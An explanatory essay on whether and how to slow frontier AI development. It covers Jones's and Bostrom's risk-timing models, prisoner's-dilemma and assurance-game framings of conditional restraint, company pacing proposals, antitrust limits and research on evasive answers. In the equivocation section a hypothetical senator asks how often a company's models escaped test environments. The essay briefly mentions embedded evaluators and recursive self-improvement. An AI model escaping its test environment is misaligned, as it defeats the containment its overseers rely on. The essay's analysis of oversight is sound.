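Very long lives affect the case for delay less than one might expect. A person who dies just before the cure for ageing arrives loses 1,400 years, but so does everybody who dies in a catastrophe. Longer lives therefore don't change the ratio between the harm from delay and the harm from catastrophe. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay a great deal, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would hardly affect them.

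In the first years, *q* would probably be far below one. Treatments take time to spread, and millions of people already die of diseases that doctors know how to prevent. The calculation also includes only deaths that the delayed systems would have prevented, because a pause in building more capable models would not stop doctors and scientists from using existing ones.

### Jones on growth and extinction

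In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to a rate *g* but brings a chance *δ* (delta) of extinction for each year that people run it. They should carry on as long as

*g* > *δv*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, which Jones chose as illustrations, running the AI is worthwhile until *v* reaches 10.

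People value life more as they get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. How fast this happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *γ* = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, so society would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, *δv* starts at 12%, and society should not run the AI at all.

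Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts AI. It gives these maximum acceptable chances of extinction:

| *γ* | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, when *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a person's life only up to a limit. The benefit of living longer has no such limit. If AI cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise to more than a quarter. The case for taking large risks therefore depends far more on AI curing disease than on it making people richer.

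Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since an extinct species loses everything that ordinary growth would have brought. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because future people would also live longer and more of them would be alive at once. The 90% figure assumes that a larger population is better in itself, which many people would dispute.

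Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. His model also offers only two choices, to adopt AI or not, although he notes that it may be best to wait while researchers reduce the risk. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model adds the option to pause, and a correction to its code in August 2025 revealed cases in which a temporary pause is the best choice.

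### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, so his latest paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), surprised some readers. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom writes that some 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die before long if nothing changes.

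He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it therefore increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success brings only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

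The 97% figure is easy to misread. It answers whether to build superintelligence now or never, and few of the people calling for a slowdown want it never to exist. Bostrom's next model asks when to launch, and the tolerable risk is much lower. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The chance of disaster is *p*₀ today, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to wait is

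*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%, the formula gives these waits:

| Chance of disaster today | Falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
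| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If safety research barely helps, waiting gains little and people die in the meantime. If it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. A long wait makes sense when the research works at a pace between these two extremes, or when the starting risk is very high.

The results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year and an average of 40 years left. In reality most deaths come in old age, and only about 0.7% of people die each year. With that rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 12 years. Twelve years is an overestimate, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. But for a delay of a year or two, 0.7% is much more accurate than 2.5%, so his model overestimates how many people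 would die during a short pause.

Bostrom also considers what else would change how long to wait before launch. The wait is usually longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value a thousandth year of life less than a fiftieth. It is shorter if the launch would make life much better, or if priority goes to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. An effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would lengthen the wait, since people could then live through decades of waiting.

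He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system. In most versions of this model, they should pause for a few months or years between building it and releasing it widely, with a shorter pause if it keeps passing safety tests and a longer one if it fails them. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to build quickly depends on being able to pause before release, and a company in a close race may not be able to.

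In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Critics in a forum discussion of the paper objected that living people also care about their children and humanity's survival. He replied that he was working out what one part of ethics implies, and did not endorse it as the whole of ethics.

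### Gradual release and the stockpile of chips

OpenAI has also argued that building AI soon can make it safer. In his 2023 post, Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see what AI can do, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. He added, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the safest combination was probably "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman thought reaching human-level AI early would slow takeoff, partly by reducing the *compute overhang*, the computing power that already exists when someone finds a way to use it for much more capable AI.

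If the supply of chips doubled every six months during a two-year halt, developers would start again with 16 times as much computing power. They might then go straight to systems far beyond any that people had learned to handle. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, add that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some time now to have more during takeoff. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late.

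Releasing models in small steps does not require building them sooner, however, because a developer can take small steps slowly. The argument for building sooner depends on chips piling up during a delay, but chipmakers produce so many largely because AI companies buy them. A long halt would reduce those purchases, and governments could limit the chips as well as the models.

OpenAI's spending is harder to reconcile with Altman's argument. In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* pointed out that this would increase the overhang he had warned about less than a year earlier. Its author later commented on the article's forum copy that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

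OpenAI could answer that only idle chips create an overhang, and that it uses its chips as soon as they arrive. In that sense, heavy spending is compatible with gradual release, since the public sees each improvement as it comes. But a company can switch chips from serving customers to AI research. If AI begins to improve itself, a larger stock of chips allows a faster takeoff, even if none of them had been idle. Heavy spending therefore weakens the claim that an early start makes takeoff slow, though not the claim that small steps are safer than a jump. In his 2023 post, Altman suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power they use for new models.

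More computing power can also make a delay more useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that does only safety research at first and then follows its original development schedule. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so if the company starts a year late, work that would have taken half its chips takes only an eighth, and it can use the rest for safety. In one scenario this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is more productive, seven and a half months of it may be enough, and customers would lose about 4%. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and the plan works only if a regulator can stop the company from using its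 extra chips to go faster.

### Narrower systems, consent and second chances

AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein but cannot plan a cyberattack. If specialised systems like it could deliver most of the cures, people could have them without the danger of superintelligence. Amodei replies that AlphaFold is only "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". He expects the largest gains from AI that does everything a biologist does, including choosing the question and designing the experiment. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but points out that progress has been slow so far. These replies give good reason to think that general systems would add something, but they do not show that those systems must be superintelligent. Every disease that a narrower system cures also lowers *q* for the rest.

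The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's consent. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people before they build superintelligence. Consent matters more when the people deciding are self-interested. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one. A 60-year-old executive who hopes to live for centuries might reasonably choose a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse.

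A defender would reply that nobody asked the dying to consent to a delay either, and that the world has never voted on a new technology. Elected governments can consent for their citizens by deciding what companies may build. This is a fair answer to the demand for a global referendum. But doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient, even to save the patient's life, and most people think it worse to impose a deadly risk than to be slow to offer a cure. Companies that rely on governments for consent must also tell legislators plainly how large they think the risk is. Altman's 2023 post called for "public consultation for major decisions".

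People can also end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, but they cannot undo extinction. Defenders of speed point out that the 60 million people who die in a year of waiting cannot be brought back either. Bostrom adds that a temporary pause could become permanent, with each generation finding a reason to put off the launch. Both points are right, and the break-even calculation already counts the deaths, but it leaves out the value of learning during the delay. If a year of research showed that the danger was small, developers could go ahead after losing one year's benefits, and if it showed that the danger was large, the delay would have prevented an irreversible launch.

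## "We would slow down if the others did"

By autumn 2026, several AI leaders agreed that the industry was moving too fast, but said no company could fix this alone. A developer that slowed down would lose customers and staff to rivals building the same systems. So these leaders offered *conditional restraint*, a promise to slow down if the others did.

A company that makes this offer is claiming that slowing down alone would achieve little and that it would slow down if its rivals did. It could be right about the first claim without being sincere about the second.

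### Two games

Suppose companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. In the tables below, the first number is an outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A company that slows down alone gets 0.

A company that races alone wins extra business, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm it along with everyone else. If it values the business more than it fears the risk, racing alone might be worth 4:

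| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

If the company fears the risk more than it values the business, racing alone might be worth only 2:

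| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an *assurance game*, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between the United States and China. Each company now prefers to slow down if it is sure enough that the other will. If B slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A should slow down when *p* is above one half. If being left behind would ruin A, so that slowing down alone is worth −2 instead of 0, *p* has to be above three-quarters. Having more rivals also makes it harder for A to be sure enough. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and a single racer would spoil the arrangement, each rival has to be about 84% likely to slow down for there to be an even chance that all of them will.

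In both tables, a company that slows down alone risks defeat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma because of that risk, but the games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma it would use the chance to pull ahead, so its promise can't be relied on without a penalty for breaking it. A fine of more than 1 point would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. In an assurance game the company would slow down too, so its promise is sincere, but it lacks proof that its rivals have slowed down. They lack the same proof about it, so it should be eager to let inspectors in.

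Companies can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each of two companies slows down as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has cheated. A company that cheats gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so on average it loses more than it gains if the chance of another round is always above one third. Recursive self-improvement could remove this deterrent by making a few months' lead permanent, because there would then be no later round in which the other company could punish the cheating.

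The game also depends on what each company believes about itself. Felstead, an antitrust researcher, points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that each developer may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a company thinks its own racing adds little risk, which puts it in the first game even if it is terrified of everyone else's racing.

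### From Davos to "An Alien Mind"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination. Amodei said he too would prefer more time, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with countries building the same technology about as fast. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out. In effect, he thought American companies were in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if the others did, but that competition from China kept them from doing so.

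On 4 June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other leading developers had slowed down. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. Anthropic warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It cited the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify an agreement, but added that such verification systems took decades to build. A company could pause by itself immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change who was in the lead.

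Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found that the proposal gave few specifics. The promise was also easy to make, because nobody could yet meet its condition. But Anthropic did commit to research on verification, which a company in an assurance game should want to fund.

In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask it to impose a slowdown immediately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. This definition is useful because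 it measures a slowdown by how much later dangerous systems arrive, whatever the companies call their policies.

The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

In "An Alien Mind", an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that he expected recursive self-improvement within a few years and thought nobody was ready for the consequences (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but could not solve the problem without wider measures, including international coordination to enforce safety standards. 杨's *AI面临失控？* ("Is AI getting out of control?") reported that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowing would become normal practice until the companies had agreed on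 those standards.

According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI announced on the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of research for every workday by a human researcher. It also aims to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years. Pachocki hopes that automated researchers will help to solve alignment. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, objected that a company arguing both that it has to be fastest and that everybody should slow down can only act on the first argument.

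Pachocki did give one example of the second half. According to Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了！* ("RSI is really here!"), OpenAI believed that a little more computing power would bring another leap in its models' mathematical ability, but reserved it for work on automated alignment. Outsiders cannot check how much computing power OpenAI held back or for how long. Its models solved several famous open problems that autumn.

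### What Amodei proposes

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He said the start of recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind about speed. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders checking that companies had done so, and stressed that it did not mean halting training.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would host *embedded evaluators*, a team from an outside organisation with lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

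Musk replied "Dario is right" the same day. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would host evaluators too. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that two of the largest developers had made the same public commitment within a day. Conditional restraint worked here as its supporters hope it will, with one company moving first and another following. But hosting evaluators was also the easiest of the three steps to copy, because a company can do it without slowing development.

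Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Their job includes checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and studying how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Such evaluators matter in an assurance game because they can tell the other companies whether the one they work inside has really slowed down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Embedded evaluators can expose a broken promise but cannot make a company keep it, so they may not be enough if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

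For the international step, Amodei describes several possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. He thinks countries could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get them to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to get them to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," much as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

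During the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including a co-founder of OpenAI, had already called on governments to reach a global agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines that forbid particular uses resemble the easiest of Amodei's agreements, and would not by themselves slow research.

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles, and Anthropic has taken steps of its own towards most of them:

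| What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes regular reports on the risks of its models |
| Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block training, internal use or release | Cannot do this alone, since only a government can force a company to stop |
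| Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer | Has begun working with them |
| A waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model can help to improve future models | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Has put off the main training of its next model from November to January |

The waiting period is the most original of these. If researchers have to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one, each round of recursive self-improvement takes longer, and evaluators have time to find out how the model behaves before it influences its successor. Meanwhile, the company can still use older models for research and sell the new one to customers.

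*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates how much time this would gain. The group's median forecast is that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if Anthropic's rule applied throughout the takeoff. The model behind these figures has wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

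Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In an earlier post, he compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the lower speed to 85. He supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to the most dangerous systems. At 14 days each, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

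Lifland also doubts the part of Amodei's proposal that would let the government block a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability before its safeguards are ready. Officials would have to judge whether a model is safe, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about that. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. However, this limit would also restrict harmless research, and it would gradually become less effective as researchers learned to do more with the same chips.

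### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI has the clearest record of stopping work. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause training, and 杨 reported in mid-August that the pause was still in force. The company also said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). It then gave Astra a limited release because the model was so good at hacking. In September Altman told staff that the company was considering a wider slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

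OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, and a few months later one of its models shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This counts against the claim that no company can stop for a few weeks without falling behind. But OpenAI stopped because of its own security failure, not out of general caution. Its pause gave competitors a chance to show that they would slow down if somebody else did. Anthropic's announced delay came four months later, and Amodei did not present it as a response to OpenAI's pause.

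That delay put off the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

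The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland suspects that this is a slight underestimate. He and Amodei may both be right, since a delay can hurt a company badly and still gain the world very little time. This supports the claim that one company slowing down alone achieves little, but the kind of slowdown also matters. The same model suggests that the 14-day waiting period would gain several times as much time if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to secure its AI model against theft, since that would make the model safer whenever it arrives.

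How much one company can delay the most advanced systems by slowing down alone also depends on how far ahead it is. If the leader stops all its frontier research for six weeks and its nearest rival is two months behind, those systems arrive up to six weeks later. If the rival is two weeks behind, they arrive at most two weeks later. Slowing down alone can therefore help while a company has a lead, but it quickly becomes useless once the lead is gone.

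The companies otherwise show little sign of slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing new models during the autumn. Anthropic also rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from Musk, so he earns money from development he says should slow down. Cancelled orders for chips or data centres would be much better evidence of a slowdown than an essay, because a company that expects to train more slowly needs less computing power. Meanwhile, investors are funding new companies to work on recursive self-improvement. 杨 names two such start-ups, which have raised $50 million and $650 million. Any agreement to slow down would have to include them too.

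OpenAI said it would hold off on selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety. Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November, less than two weeks before Amodei revealed the training delay. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was "very concerned about all this" but not concerned enough to postpone the sale. Selling shares pays for more computing power, and it gives the company shareholders who may object the next time it wants to delay a model. But the sale does not itself make a model more capable, and the company could also use the money for safety research.

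### "Agree not to build it"

David Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman that they were already free to slow down, since they ran the leading companies. Sacks had left his White House post as AI adviser in March but still chaired the President's council of science advisers. He wrote that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned whether METR was independent.

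Sacks is right about much of this. Anthropic did not need permission to delay its training run, and OpenAI did not need permission to pause. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But Sacks also told the companies to agree with each other, which, unlike acting alone, is risky under antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, which means that no justification can save them. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause looks very much like one. Felstead compares three ways of arranging it:

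- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little antitrust concern, because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and tells developers when to stop. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- The companies promise one another that they will pause. This risks being illegal per se.

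Enforceable commitments, notice to rivals and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also make it easier for a court to find an illegal agreement. The companies could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument. A court might treat a risk of mass death differently. But a company that lost might have to pay three times the damage, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

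Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. He wrote that governments would not have to take part, only permit the discussions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products could also use the meetings to protect their market. Felstead wants a narrow exception with conditions that prevent this. He thinks Congress could solve the problem more cleanly by requiring every developer to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

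Sacks's preferred alternative is product liability, which lets victims sue after a product has harmed them. It gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei wants safety laws as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability alone is not enough. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability just by complying with a new federal law, which answers part of Sacks's complaint.

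Even a perfect agreement between American companies would leave out China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) backs President Trump, who rejected the call to slow down. The Huxiu commentary makes the opposite accusation, that a country that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down, and that international audits and standards would turn the leaders' advantage into law. An assurance game is hard to solve when people in each country think a slowdown would help the other. In September, the American and Chinese governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help each of them learn about an accident, but it cannot prove that either has slowed down.

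Amodei thinks the American lead, together with stronger chip controls, leaves room for some caution at home. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, and therefore requires a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if talks fail. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, and about whether China would treat an American pause as a reason to negotiate or a chance to overtake.

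Congress can meet the companies' condition, at least within the United States, by passing a law that slows all of them down. In both games above, each company gets 3 if everyone slows down and 1 if everyone races, so each has reason to support such a law even if it would never slow down alone. A company might reasonably oppose a particular bill because it was badly written or let foreign rivals pull ahead. But if a company opposed every binding limit, its preferences would match neither game, because it would be choosing the race over a slowdown that included its rivals.

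## How researchers tell an answer from an evasion

Legislators have to ask a company's leaders what its promise to slow down means. Some replies sound like answers but leave out what the questioner wanted to know. Psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have developed ways to recognise such replies, mostly by studying interviews with politicians.

Suppose a senator asks a chief executive how many times the company's models have escaped from a test environment, and the true number is four. "None" would be a lie. "I won't discuss our internal tests" would be a refusal. "I don't know" would be honest if the executive had never seen the figure. "At least two" would be true but partial. "We test our models more thoroughly than anyone else" would be an equivocation. It may well be true, but it doesn't give the number, and the senator may not notice until the hearing is over. A refusal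 or an honest "I don't know" also leaves the question unanswered, but the senator knows it wasn't answered and can ask for a reason or try somebody else.

Honest ignorance is the hardest of these to tell from evasion. The psychologist Peter Bull writes in *Piers Morgan interviews Donald Trump* that the former British prime minister John Major specialised in pleading ignorance, and that Trump sometimes did the same. It helps to ask whether someone in the speaker's job would normally know the answer. No AI executive knows the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but they should all know whether their company has ever delayed a model for safety reasons.

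### Why people equivocate

The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues developed the main theory of equivocation, which Bull explains in *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003). They argue that people typically equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences but the questioner still expects a reply, a situation they call an *avoidance-avoidance conflict*. For example, someone who dislikes a friend's gift and is asked "Did you like the gift?" may say "I appreciate your thoughtfulness" to avoid either lying or hurting the friend.

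Bavelas and her colleagues tested the theory by describing such situations to people and collecting their replies. Judges rated how clear each reply was, whether it gave the speaker's own opinion, whether it addressed the person who had asked, and whether it answered the question. Replies were significantly more equivocal when the situation contained a conflict.

An AI executive faces a conflict of this kind when a legislator asks how likely the company's systems are to cause a catastrophe. A high figure would alarm the public, might help someone suing the company, and could drive away investors. A very low figure would damage the executive's credibility, especially after earlier warnings, and would look terrible after an accident. "I don't know" would likely prompt the question of why the company is building the systems. The theory therefore predicts that even a sincere executive will be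 tempted to equivocate. Direct answers are still possible, as Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction shows.

Companies may also benefit from being vague. Improbable Research's *Nonstraightforwardness* (2012) describes two experiments by Susan Kline and colleagues on how people judge companies' messages. When every direct answer had a drawback, people thought equivocal messages were appropriate, and these messages were associated with a better corporate reputation. Otherwise, direct messages did better.

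### How often politicians answer

Bull counts a response as a reply only if it gives the information requested, and as a non-reply if it gives none of it. Incomplete or implied answers fall in between. In 33 televised interviews with British party leaders, the politicians replied to 46% of questions. Sandra Harris's independent study of other interviews found a reply rate of 39%. Diana, Princess of Wales, replied to 78% of Martin Bashir's questions, and two other non-politicians replied to 70% and 89% of theirs. But those are only three interviews, and all three people may have wanted to tell their story.

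The 2001 British election provided a better test, because members of the public questioned the party leaders alongside professional interviewers. Bull analysed six of these sessions:

| | Questions that created a conflict | Questions that got a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 19% | 73% |
| Professional interviewers | 58% | 47% |

A voter asked Tony Blair why the railways were in a worse state after four years of his government. Blair could answer that by blaming long underinvestment. The interviewer David Dimbleby then asked whether he was ashamed of the railways. "Yes" would have embarrassed the government and "no" would have been hard to believe, so Blair said he was "not proud" of them.

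The same politicians were much more forthcoming when the questions were easier, which suggests that their evasiveness is not simply a fixed trait. But the comparison does not prove that the conflicts caused the evasions, because politicians may also try harder to answer voters, and researchers have to judge which questions create a conflict.

The reply rate can be much lower in Parliament. Bull and Strawson, in *Can't answer?*, studied 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions and found that Theresa May replied to 11% of the questions from Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition. She mostly ignored his questions, modified them, or suggested that she had already answered. *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* reports that Bull's list of ways not to reply has grown from 35 to 43. One technique Bull noticed in May's interviews is to give a non-specific response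 to a specific question. For example, according to Jessica Bott, when Andrew Marr asked May whether Britain should have access to the single European market, she said she wanted "the best possible deal".

### Michael Howard and Jeremy Paxman

In May 1997 Jeremy Paxman of the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Michael Howard, who was running for the Conservative leadership. As home secretary, Howard had dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the prison service. Lewis said Howard had wanted him to suspend the governor of Parkhurst prison and had threatened to overrule him. Paxman asked Howard whether he had made the threat.

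The transcript in LIDILEM's *The famous Paxman-Michael Howard interview* (2025) shows that Paxman asked Howard nine times whether he had threatened to overrule Lewis, and pointed out three more times that Howard had not answered. Howard replied that he was not entitled to instruct Lewis and had not done so, that he had not overruled him, and that the governor "was not suspended". These statements could all be true whether or not he had made the threat. Near the end he openly replaced the question, saying that "the question is what was I entitled to do".

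Equivocation theory fits the exchange well. Answering "yes" would have suggested that Howard had threatened to use a power he said he lacked. It might also have cast doubt on his statement to the House of Commons, and he had just said he would change nothing in it. Answering "no" would have meant calling Lewis a liar, which Paxman had already invited him to do.

The Independent reported that when Paxman asked again years later, Howard answered, "As it happens, I didn't." The Home Office then released papers that only partly supported his denials, according to LCCSA's *Secret Home Office papers on prison row fail to clear Howard*. If his later answer was true, he had spent the original interview avoiding a question he could truthfully have answered "no". An evasion is therefore poor evidence that the speaker is hiding something, or of what it might be.

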